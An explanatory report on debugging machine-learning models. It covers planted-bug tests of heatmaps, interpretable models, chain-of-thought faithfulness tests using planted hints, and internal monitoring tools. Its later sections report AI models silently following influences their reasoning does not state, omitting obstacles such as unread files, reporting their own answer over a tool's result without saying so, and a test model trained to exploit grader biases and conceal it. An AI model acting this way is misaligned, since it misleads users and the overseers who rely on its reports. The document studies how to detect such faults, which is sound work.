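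Rewards can change that calculation. In another of the maze experiments, participants accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. A reviewer whose employer measures only how many files she closes has an incentive to check less carefully.

Operators can also use software to select which cases a person reviews. Cohen and colleagues used the puzzle answers of people who had seen the AI's probabilities to calculate what would have happened if the AI's answer had been accepted without review whenever its probability was clearly higher than the alternatives'. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5 to 69.5 percent. But the share of the AI's wrong answers that people corrected would have fallen from 37.5 to 31.2 percent, because some of the answers accepted without review were wrong.

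Feedback might help reviewers learn which outputs to doubt. An operator could tell them how appeals against their decisions ended, or add old cases that contain known errors to their work and reveal the errors afterwards. These old cases would mainly train reviewers to spot the kinds of error that someone has already caught.

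## How operators find faults in a model by inspecting it

A reviewer who catches a wrong output stops one error, but the operator's engineers can look for its cause, because they have the training data and the model and can run the model on any input. Many organisations already use explanations for this purpose. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites a survey by Umang Bhatt and colleagues that found organisations often used explanations only internally, for troubleshooting.

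### Three kinds of bug

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) defines a bug as contamination in the way a model learns or predicts that makes it produce wrong outputs or learn associations that lead to them. The paper classifies bugs by where the contamination enters.

Training data is contaminated when it contains wrong labels or spurious correlations, such as a blue sky behind every bird in the training photos. A model is contaminated when its parameters are damaged, for example by a coding mistake that resets some of them to random values. Input is contaminated at the time of use when new cases differ from the training data or software prepares them differently.

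If the incomes in its training data were correct, the lender that recorded weekly pay as monthly pay had contaminated input, so its engineers could study the model for months without finding a fault in it.

### Tests with planted bugs

Adebayo and colleagues planted bugs in image classifiers, so they knew what a good explanation should reveal. They then tried heatmaps from 15 feature attribution methods, including LIME.

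To create a spurious correlation, researchers put every bird on a sky background and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network could then sort 97 percent of pictures of sky and bamboo that contained no animal, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. Heatmaps from several explanation methods revealed this reliance on the background. The researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlighted only the background, weighted by the scores the method gave the same background with no animal in it. On a scale where 1 means identical and random noise scores almost 0, the methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98. Against a stricter ideal that shaded the whole background evenly, most scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but two scored below 0.1.

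Heatmaps were much less useful for finding wrong labels. The researchers swapped the labels on 10 percent of the training pictures. For each mislabelled picture, they compared the resulting network's heatmap with one from a network that had learned the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so an engineer could not have told from the heatmap which label was wrong. A likely reason is that a heatmap shows where the important pixels are, and a bird is in the same place whatever its label.

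To simulate a faulty model, researchers reset a network's layers to random values one at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. Several methods, including guided backpropagation, kept producing nearly the same heatmaps while the upper layers were random. To simulate unsuitable input, the researchers gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on handwritten digits, animals or everyday objects. Some of the heatmaps looked much like those from a network trained on clothing, although for most methods the pixel rankings were almost unrelated. An engineer comparing the heatmaps by eye could easily miss the mismatch.

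The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling software that identifies dog breeds. Participants saw the software's predictions with heatmaps and rated, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend it for sale. The median rating was 3 or 4 for a sound model, depending on the type of heatmap, and 2 or 3 for one that relied on the background of the picture. Most people noticed that the second model's heatmaps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, yet some still recommended it. They rejected models with other bugs more firmly, but mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong.

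Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might rely less on predictions in a task they know nothing about. A loan officer can't look at an application and see that "will default" is the wrong prediction, the way a dog owner can see that a poodle is not a beagle.

### Confirming a suspected fault and discovering a new one

In those tests the researchers knew about the sky and the bamboo, but an engineer checking a new model doesn't know what to look for. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the image.

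Researchers trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photos, and planted one of three false cues linked to a particular class: a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check whether a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had not assigned to that class and counted how many switched to it. They called a network faulty if more than 85 percent switched, and normal if fewer than 10 percent did.

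The tests covered three families of explanation: feature attributions, concept activation and training-point ranking. In concept activation, an engineer supplies examples of a concept, such as hospital tags, and software measures how much the model's output depends on it. Training-point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced a prediction.

When the researchers looked for a known cue, attributions and concept activation could usually reveal the tag or the stripes but were less reliable for the blur. Training-point ranking returned more images containing the cue, provided the test image also contained it. When the researchers treated the cue as unknown, none of the three families of methods reliably revealed it. For example, concept activation gave similar results for faulty and normal networks if nobody had thought to test "tag" as a concept.

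The figures for attributions are less clear-cut than that conclusion. On hand X-rays without a tag, three of the four methods produced different heatmaps for the faulty and normal networks, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which the researchers classed as weak by their rule of thumb. But an engineer with one network has no normal version to compare it with, and a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. Attributions also raised false alarms by highlighting the tag in networks that ignored it.

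In another experiment, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale of 1 to 5. About half of them had trained a model before. The researchers warned some participants about possible false cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
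| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and concept activation explanations rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, explanations raised some doubts about it, lowering its median rating from 4 to 3. But people who saw influential training examples were just as doubtful about the normal model.

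An engineer who already suspects that a model relies on a tag hardly needs an explanation to confirm it. She can paste the tag onto a hundred images and count how many predictions change, as the researchers did to establish which networks were faulty. Explanations would be most valuable for discovering faults that nobody suspects, but they performed worst at this in these experiments.

### Faults discovered with heatmaps

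Inspection has nevertheless uncovered faults that nobody had planted. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers that both did very well on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photos. For pictures of horses, one classifier's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the other's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source.

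The researchers confirmed the fault by experiment. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly reduced the classifier's confidence, and adding one to a picture of a Ferrari changed its output from "car" to "horse". The "Clever Hans" of the title was a horse that responded to the facial expressions of the people questioning him, which made him seem to understand human language (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

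This discovery is compatible with the later, more discouraging experiments. The 2022 test of unknown cues used images without the cue, whereas anyone looking through the horse pictures would soon see a source tag. If a fifth of the pictures have a tag, a random sample of ten has an 89 percent chance of including at least one tagged picture. If only one picture in 200 had a tag, the chance would be about 5 percent. A source tag, unlike a slight blur, is also easy to see and obviously unrelated to horses.

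Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis to examine more than a small sample of images. Software computes a heatmap for every image in a class and groups similar heatmaps, and a person then examines the groups. For horse images, the method found four groups: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, tags in upright pictures, and tags in wide ones.

The method also exposed a fault in the classifier that had seemed sound. The classifier's software added a border to make each picture square, and the network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by the plain blue borders this produced. The researchers had earlier inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this. Changing how the software filled the border strongly affected the network's output.

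### How a readable model exposed the asthma rule

The best-known fault that people found by reading a model concerns pneumonia, and Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe it in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested ways of predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with a ranking accuracy of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler model that gives each input a single weight.

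One system that learned readable rules from patient records produced a rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The records did show this pattern, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have denied patients with asthma the care that had kept them alive.

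The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to remove it. They rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received unusually intensive care, for example, the networks might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The researchers chose logistic regression, in which they could change the weight on asthma directly.

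Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a generalised additive model, which is more flexible than logistic regression but still readable. If p is the probability of death, the model calculates

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, and each fⱼ is a curve, learned from the data, that shows how many points each value of one input adds or subtracts. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of inputs, such as age and cancer. The pneumonia model had 46 inputs and 10 pairs, so a doctor could see the whole model in 56 charts.

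On each chart, values above zero raise the predicted risk and values below zero lower it. The chart for asthma showed that it lowered the risk, a pattern any doctor would recognise as dangerous. The charts also revealed problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk too, probably for similar reasons. The heart-rate chart had an odd shape because the records gave a rate of zero for 91 percent of patients and contained no rates between 40 and 120. Hospital staff had apparently entered normal rates as zero.

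Engineers can correct the asthma rule without retraining the model. Suppose a patient's baseline and other points add to −1.5, and asthma contributes −0.5. Her total of −2.0 corresponds to a 12 percent predicted risk of death. If an engineer sets the asthma chart to zero, her total becomes −1.5 and her predicted risk rises to 18 percent. If doctors instead redraw the chart so that asthma adds 0.5, her predicted risk rises to 27 percent. A hospital that admits everyone above 15 percent would have sent her home under the original model but would admit her after either change.

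Someone has to decide whether a pattern in a chart is a fault. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) points out that the original pneumonia model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment. An insurer forecasting deaths among patients who will receive the usual care should keep the asthma rule, because patients with asthma are less likely to die under that care.

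### The case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that operators should use models people can read instead of adding post-hoc explanations to models they can't. A post-hoc explanation cannot match the model on every input, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong the other 10 percent, and users don't know when. Engineers looking for a fault then have to troubleshoot both the original model and the explanation.

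Even an explanation that predicts a model's outputs well can misrepresent how the model produces them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. ProPublica approximated it with a simple formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS might not use race, because age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, could produce the same pattern.

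Rudin also argues that complexity itself causes errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries about each person. If staff mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3 percent of forms with three entries. According to Rudin, a model with three short rules based mainly on age and past crimes predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. Companies have little reason to offer such a model, because customers could copy its rules onto a card instead of paying for each prediction.

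Rudin proposed that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning*, this would probably rule out black boxes for nearly all high-stakes decisions.

Inaccurate explanations are a more serious problem for some uses than for others. A lender that gives a borrower the wrong reason for its decision misinforms her, and she can't check the reason against the model. An engineer can test an explanation before relying on it, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did by moving the source tag. A method that is wrong one time in ten may still save the engineer time, though it can also miss the fault she needs to find.

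### How much accuracy an interpretable model costs

Rudin calls it a myth that complex models are more accurate on data in which each column has a clear meaning, such as income or age. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York, different algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 percent on the same data. Being able to read the models helped the team more, because it let them find and correct errors in the data.

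Several measurements support Rudin. In the pneumonia study, the additive model's ranking accuracy was 0.857, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and are hard to read. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared an additive model with nine alternatives on health survey data. The additive model scored 0.8430, compared with 0.8439 for CatBoost, a widely used type of boosted trees, and 0.8440 for TabICL, a large pre-trained model for tables. The additive model took a tenth of a second to make predictions for 88,413 people, while TabICL took about 19 minutes.

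Other results show a small loss in performance. The interpretable neural network in *XNNTab* (2025) matched XGBoost, another type of boosted trees, on two datasets and did slightly worse on three. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) argues that the best models for tables are now pre-trained ones broadly like TabICL, which are hard to make interpretable and still limited to smaller datasets. Such models had no meaningful advantage on the health survey, but one dataset can't show whether they would have one in lending or insurance.

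The loss of accuracy also depends on how simple the model has to be. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, tested several interpretable models on records of bike rentals. The typical error was 142 for a linear model, about 100 for an additive model with one curve per input, and 49 for the best additive model that also used pairs of inputs. On diabetes data, the same steps raised ranking accuracy only from 0.825 to 0.829 and then 0.831. Bike rentals probably depend more on combinations of inputs.

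Koike argues that the charts for pairs are often too irregular for anyone to check against what experts know. His alternative allows each pair only one smooth hill or valley. With 15 such shapes, the typical error on the bike data was 66, much lower than with single curves but higher than with unrestricted pairs. An operator that has already ruled out black boxes may therefore still have to give up some accuracy to get charts that people can check.

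Most of this evidence concerns tabular data, so it applies more directly to loans and insurance claims than to the moderation of posts. A moderation classifier takes words and pixels as input, and a single word or pixel means little on its own. Rudin thinks engineers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images.

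### What a readable model can still hide

A model can be too large to inspect in full even when each of its parts is easy to read. Caruana and colleagues built an additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It was as accurate as boosted trees, but it had 4,456 terms, and spending a minute on each term's chart would take about 74 hours. The researchers instead looked at the terms that mattered most for individual patients, which makes it easy to miss a faulty term that matters for only a few patients.

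Inspection can also miss that an input is a proxy for something the model isn't given. A lender's scorecard might subtract points for certain postcodes. Anyone reading it can see how many points it subtracts for each postcode, but not whether the postcodes are a proxy for ethnicity. To find out, the lender would need data on applicants' ethnicity, or a good estimate of it. The three-rule alternative to COMPAS has the same problem, since age and criminal history are correlated with race. Rudin claims only that people can detect and debate such bias more easily when they can see the rules.

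Proxies also complicate repairs. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing inputs and retraining an additive model will change the charts for related inputs. If engineers deleted asthma from the pneumonia data and retrained, the charts for wheezing and chronic lung disease might show part of its effect. The false reassurance would then be spread over several charts, where a doctor might not recognise it. Setting the asthma chart to zero leaves the other charts unchanged, but they may already contain some of the same effect.

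### How practitioners look for faults

Engineers can use explanations to find many faults in a model if they have good tools and some prompting. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2022), 18 machine learning practitioners each spent an hour with a faulty classifier for ten species of bird. For example, the researchers had trained it on pictures in which every Gila woodpecker appeared with a cactus. Participants could look at heatmaps, search for features such as "cactus", and see which features the model associated with each species.

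Two-thirds of the participants found bugs. The average was 3.5 bugs with suitable corrections, and some experienced participants found up to seven. One proposed correction was to treat red male and yellow female pine grosbeaks as separate classes, because the model confused the females with goldfinches. However, the researchers pointed out four specific failures to everyone during the session, and their charts omit three experienced participants who found fewer than two bugs. The study also had no comparison group without explanations, so some participants might have done as well just by looking at the pictures.

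Participants often missed cases in which the model was right for the wrong reason. They usually started from wrong predictions and didn't consider that the model might be relying on a cactus in the picture to identify a species accurately. Some assumed that whatever a heatmap highlighted in a correct prediction must be a sensible feature. One participant decided after a few pictures that the model relied too much on colour, found more pictures that seemed to confirm it, and stopped looking for anything else.

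Practitioners make little use of explanations when they choose their own methods. For *Faulty or Ready?* (2023), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners about how they would check a model that identifies rooms for blind people. Many started with a confusion matrix, a table showing how often the model mistakes each class for another. Heatmaps were almost the only kind of explanation they mentioned, and none of the practitioners used the debugging tools that researchers have developed. One said he stopped looking at heatmaps once a model reached 99.9 percent accuracy.

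The model was trained on pictures from the web, while its users would take their own photos at home, so there was good reason to look for hidden faults. But three-quarters of the more experienced participants discussed looking for such faults only when the interviewers prompted them. Most participants tested a suspected cause by changing the model and seeing whether it improved. Only three described a more direct test, such as covering everything that isn't white in a kitchen picture and seeing whether the model becomes more confident.

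### Searching for groups of errors

Engineers can also look for groups of cases in which a model is often wrong, which requires no explanation of the model. They take cases with known correct answers, group them by recorded features such as language, region or data source, and calculate the error rate in each group. A confusion matrix is a simple version that groups cases by class. More complex software tries many combinations of features or groups cases that resemble one another.

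Suppose experts check a platform's classifier on 10,000 posts and find 500 errors, a rate of 5 percent. Of the 10,000 posts, 300 quote a slogan in order to criticise it, as the history teacher's did, and the classifier is wrong about 120 of these. The error rate is 40 percent in this group and about 4 percent in the rest. Operators cannot see this problem from the overall rate, but they can find it by counting the errors in the group once someone has marked which posts quote slogans critically.

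Searching many groups of cases for faults also produces false alarms. If engineers check 200 groups in which nothing is wrong, with a statistical test that has a 5 percent false alarm rate, they should expect about ten to look faulty. They need to check any suspicious group on new cases before changing the model.

Such a search would have missed the asthma rule. Patients with asthma died less often in the hospital records, so the model's predictions for them were accurate. A doctor could recognise the danger only by seeing the rule and knowing how hospitals had treated those patients. The source tags would also have been easy to miss unless someone had thought to sort the pictures by whether they had a tag.

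Engineers could combine the two approaches by finding a group with many errors and then using explanations to look for what its members have in common. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni pointed out in 2021 that explaining every prediction separately takes a great deal of work, while an explanation of a whole complex model tends to reveal large faults and miss subtle ones. They suggested that explaining a group of errors at once might avoid both problems, but knew of no study that had used this method to debug language software.

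In lending, selective labels limit any search for errors, because the lender has no repayment records for the people it refused, but it can still compare the inputs. In the weekly-pay example, the incomes recorded from the misread feed are less than a quarter of the true ones, so a table of average recorded income by payroll company would reveal the fault without repayment records or an explanation of the model.

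## Language models: stated reasons, omissions and internal activity

To learn why a scoring model refused a loan, someone has to read its charts or run separate explanation software. A language model can easily write an explanation of its own output. But because it is trained to produce plausible text, the reason it gives may sound plausible and still have had nothing to do with the output.

### A denial letter drafted by a language model

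Suppose a health insurer gives a language model a request for knee surgery, along with the policy and the patient's file. The model recommends denial and drafts a letter saying that the file doesn't document the required six weeks of physical therapy. The file also contains an old note in which a reviewer wrote "probably deny" about a different request. When an engineer deletes the note and runs the case again, the model recommends approval.

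The patient can check her therapy records to see whether the stated reason is true, but she can't check whether it is faithful, meaning that it names what actually led to the output. The reason might be true but unfaithful if her file lacks the therapy record and the model approves other patients with the same gap. She could submit the record and get a second denial for a different reason, because the note is still in her file. An engineer who trusted the letter would look for a fault in how the insurer collects therapy records. In lending, such a letter could also break the law, since US lenders must give the reasons they actually used.

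Some designs practically guarantee unfaithful letters. For example, an insurer might have other software make the decision and then ask a language model to justify it. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) uses a very similar instruction to produce after-the-fact reasoning for experiments, giving a model the answer to a problem and asking for convincing steps that lead to it. An insurer with this design should at least give the language model the real grounds for the decision and have it do only the wording.

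### Testing stated reasons with planted hints

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers usually test whether this reasoning is faithful by planting a hint. The version in *CRoS* (2026) starts with questions the model answers correctly. Researchers add a hint that points to a wrong answer and keep the cases in which the model switches to it. Because the model was right without the hint, the hint probably caused the switch. Another language model then reads the reasoning and judges whether it acknowledges the hint's influence:

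faithfulness = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

If a model switches to the hinted answer on 80 of 500 questions and acknowledges the hint in 20 of those, it scores 25 percent. The other 420 questions don't count because the hint didn't change the model's answer, so there was no influence to acknowledge. *CRoS* uses open-ended questions, so the model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by chance.

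The hints in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) include a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C, and a snippet of grading code that gives option C as the correct answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used several kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its stated reasoning mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time on average. The figure for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was 39 percent.

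Scores from different papers are hard to compare because researchers disagree about what counts as acknowledging a hint. Suppose a model's reasoning notes that the user suggested C, then argues for C only on its merits. This counts as an acknowledgement under the grading instructions in *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), which require only some sign of awareness that someone suggested an answer. Under the scheme in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), the same reasoning would only count as mentioning the hint. A separate label covers reasoning that treats the hint as grounds for the answer, which is what an engineer looking for the cause of an error needs.

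### When the influence comes from a retrieved file

In most of these tests the hint is in the user's message, whereas the reviewer's note in the example was buried in a file that software had fetched. Gema, Rajani and colleagues compared the two situations in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026). They tested 15 models that anyone can download, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, on questions where people's values or expertise differ, such as whether a county should resettle Afghan refugees. Each model also received information about the user's leanings, either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails and browsing history. This information arrived either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call, a request the model makes to other software.

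The researchers counted an answer only if the same model had taken no firm position without the information. Let c be the share of answers that followed the user's preference, and v the share of those in which the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. The share that followed the preference silently is then

c × (1 − v)

If half of the answers follow the preference and 40 percent of those say so, 30 percent of all answers follow it silently.

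All 15 models stated the decision less often when the information came through a tool, and less often when it was raw material instead of a summary. Averaged over raw material and summaries, v was 8 percentage points lower for tool results with GLM 5.2 and 77 points lower with OLMo 3.1-32B. The OLMo figure overstates the problem because that model seldom followed preferences it got from tools. As a share of all answers, silent adoption was higher for tool results by between 3 points (Gemma 4-E4B) and 21 points (Qwen 3.5-27B).

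Failure to understand the raw material doesn't seem to explain these results. When the researchers asked 11 of the models to identify the user's leaning from the material alone, each was right more than 80 percent of the time. The exact levels are less certain because they depend on which model judged the reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge for the main results. A second judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, found more stated decisions for every model, though the main comparisons came out the same way.

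The insurer's file combines the two conditions in which models least often disclosed what had influenced them. Disclosure rates for insurance claims could be quite different, however, because the influence is a reviewer's note rather than a user's political preference.

Gema and colleagues tried to reduce silent adoption by instructing models to attribute every relevant piece of information and state how it had shaped the answer. The difference in silent adoption between tool results and user messages shrank in seven models and grew in four. In four of the seven, it shrank mostly because silent adoption of information in the user's message rose, which is no improvement. The instruction worked as intended with GLM 5.2, where silent adoption of tool results fell by 4.5 points, and with two DeepSeek V4 models. An insurer would have to test the instruction on its own model before relying on it.

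Raising GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort from medium to high also reduced its silent adoption by 5 to 12 points, but DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no clear change at its higher setting.

Gema and colleagues also measured how much the reasoning helps a checker. When GPT-5.6-Luna looked for answers tailored to the user, its ranking accuracy was between 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. Seeing the reasoning added only 0.01 to 0.02 when the information about the user was in the user's message, and made no clear difference when it came from a tool. For GPT-4o-mini, a weaker checker, the reasoning added 0.02 to 0.03 in every condition. Most of what either checker could detect was already visible in the answer and the material it was based on.

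Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The insurer's engineer found the note without relying on the model's reasoning, by removing a document and running the case again. A full search of the file's 40 documents takes 400 runs, with ten runs for each deletion to allow for random variation. If the model recommends denial in nine of ten runs with the note and one of ten without it, she has strong evidence that the note is the cause. If either of two documents would lead to a denial on its own, she would have to delete both at once to see the effect.

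### Obstacles that go unmentioned

A letter can also mislead by leaving something out. Suppose the insurer's software failed to open the scanned therapy record, and the model writes that there is no record of physical therapy. A reviewer would read this as a fact about the patient because the letter doesn't mention the software failure.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports this kind of omission in its newest models. The models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions.

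People notice omissions less easily than false statements. Users could see in GPT-4o's replies the flattery that led to its rollback, but a letter that doesn't mention an unread document looks like any other letter. Instructions like those in Codex help only as far as the model follows them. A more dependable option in this case is for the software that tries to open a document to record the failure. If the insurer prints a list of failed steps above every draft, the reviewer will see that the therapy record exists and that nobody has read it.

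### Translating internal activity into text

Engineers who can't rely on a model's stated reasons can examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each token (a word or part of a word). Anthropic's interpretability team long hoped to use activations to work out a model's mechanisms in full. Lindsey wrote in the team's update of 3 December 2026 that this has proved difficult, but that translating activations into text is proving tractable. The translation tools underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team now concentrates on safety work that can bring benefits within 18 months, including finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published a year earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar move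 away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one such tool. It uses two modified copies of the model. The first turns an activation h into a short description z, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average error

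‖h − r(z)‖²

where r(z) is the reconstruction. A description that leaves out much of what the activation encodes should lead to a poor reconstruction. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect, the finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The formula doesn't require descriptions to be true, or even readable. To keep them readable, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary text summaries. The descriptions still contain many false statements, such as a reference to a Korean chronicle that wasn't mentioned in the text being processed. Statements are right more often when they concern the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recur over several neighbouring tokens. Engineers can check a claim about the text against the text itself, but they can't check a claim about what the model was planning this way. Fraser-Taliente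 and colleagues use the tool mainly to come up with hypotheses, which they then test by other methods.

The tool also needs a lot of compute, because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Using it on every token of a 10,000-token claim file would mean generating five million tokens, so engineers have to choose which passages to examine.

### Two faults in Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne", so the mention of vodka was probably not the trigger. In all five conversations they examined, each with a different language, the descriptions named that language well before the model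 began writing in it.

The model seemed to be looking for small signs of the user's "real" native language. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated a question into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

A simpler method would probably have found them too. Language-detection software can list every training example whose question and answer are in different languages, and this is a fairly obvious search to try when a model answers an English question in Russian. The list would include legitimate translation exercises, so someone would have to read a sample. The descriptions did make it unnecessary for the researchers to pursue the vodka theory, but swapping one word was enough to test it.

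Automated tests of the model's behaviour revealed the second fault, in which it sometimes ignored a tool's result. In one test, the user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. A user who had asked for the tool's result would still want to know that the tool had returned a different number.

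The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on that figure. A second technique, which estimates how strongly internal features influence an output, supported this account. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive.

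Engineers can detect this fault without examining the model's internals, by using a short program to compare the tool's output with the number in the reply. They could also test the proposed cause from outside by giving the model sums too hard for it to do without the tool. If it then reports the tool's results accurately, its own earlier answer probably caused the fault. It would be much harder to tell from behaviour alone whether the model had intended to deceive.

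### Comparing internal tools with a text search

Both faults had visible symptoms, so the researchers knew where to start. In a more controlled test, Anthropic planted a hidden cause in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 and had an AI agent look for it. The model had learned from invented documents that the software scoring its answers during training had biases, such as favoring chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to exploit these biases and conceal this. The agent succeeded if it discovered this common cause of the model's odd habits.

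Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to the training data succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with the translation tool and less than 3 percent of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. When agents could search the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, a plain text search worked well and the translation tool added nothing. Agents with access to all the training data did worse than those with only this part, because they mostly searched data from later stages of training. The translation tool did help these agents. It seems most useful when engineers lack the relevant data or don't know where to look in it.

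In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study of downloadable models, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An operator that already has a few thousand labelled errors may therefore do better to train a classifier on them.

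An insurer that rents a model over the internet usually has no access to its activations or training data. It can rerun cases and check logs, but must rely on the developer to inspect the model's internals. An insurer that downloads a model and trains it further on its own past decisions can do more. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find behaviour that the extra training had introduced. The insurer could use this comparison to look for behaviour its model had learned from old denials, then test any suspicion by changing the relevant detail in real files.

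## Finding systematic errors from many individual reports

An engineer who suspects a fault can rerun hundreds of files, but a refused applicant has only her own. If her file contains a wrong entry, she can't tell whether a clerk made one mistake or the software misreads every file like hers. To find out, someone has to gather other people's files and compare them.

Explaining each decision separately doesn't reveal systematic errors. Suppose a lender's scorecard fails anyone who has been in their current job for less than two years, which excludes 300 of 1,000 applicants in one ethnic group and 100 of 1,000 in another. All 400 refused applicants receive the same accurate reason, "length of employment", and none of them can tell from their own notice that the lender refused one group three times as often. To compare the refusal rates, someone who collected all 400 notices would still need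 to know how many people in each group had applied.

Even then, the gap would not prove an error. People who recently changed jobs may default more often, as the scorecard predicts, or the scorecard may be accurate for only one of the groups. To find out, the lender would need repayment records for each group, including for people it refused.

### Comparing a group's share of reports with its share of the population

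*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to find harmed groups from individual reports. Anyone who thinks a system has harmed them can send a report with details such as age, sex and race. The method compares each group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who dealt with the system. Groups can overlap and need not be demographic. In the weekly-pay example, one group could be people paid through a particular payroll company, if the report form asked for the company's name.

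Let μ₀ be a group's share of all applicants and μ its share of the reports. The test looks for groups with μ > βμ₀, where β is a factor chosen in advance, such as 1.2. But some people report harms that did not happen, and many harmed people never report. To connect reports with harm, Dai and colleagues use the ratio of reports to harms, both for the whole population and for the group G:

ρ = P(report) / P(harm)

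ρ_G = P(report | G) / P(harm | G)

By Bayes' rule, μ/μ₀ equals P(report | G) / P(report). Substituting the two ratios gives

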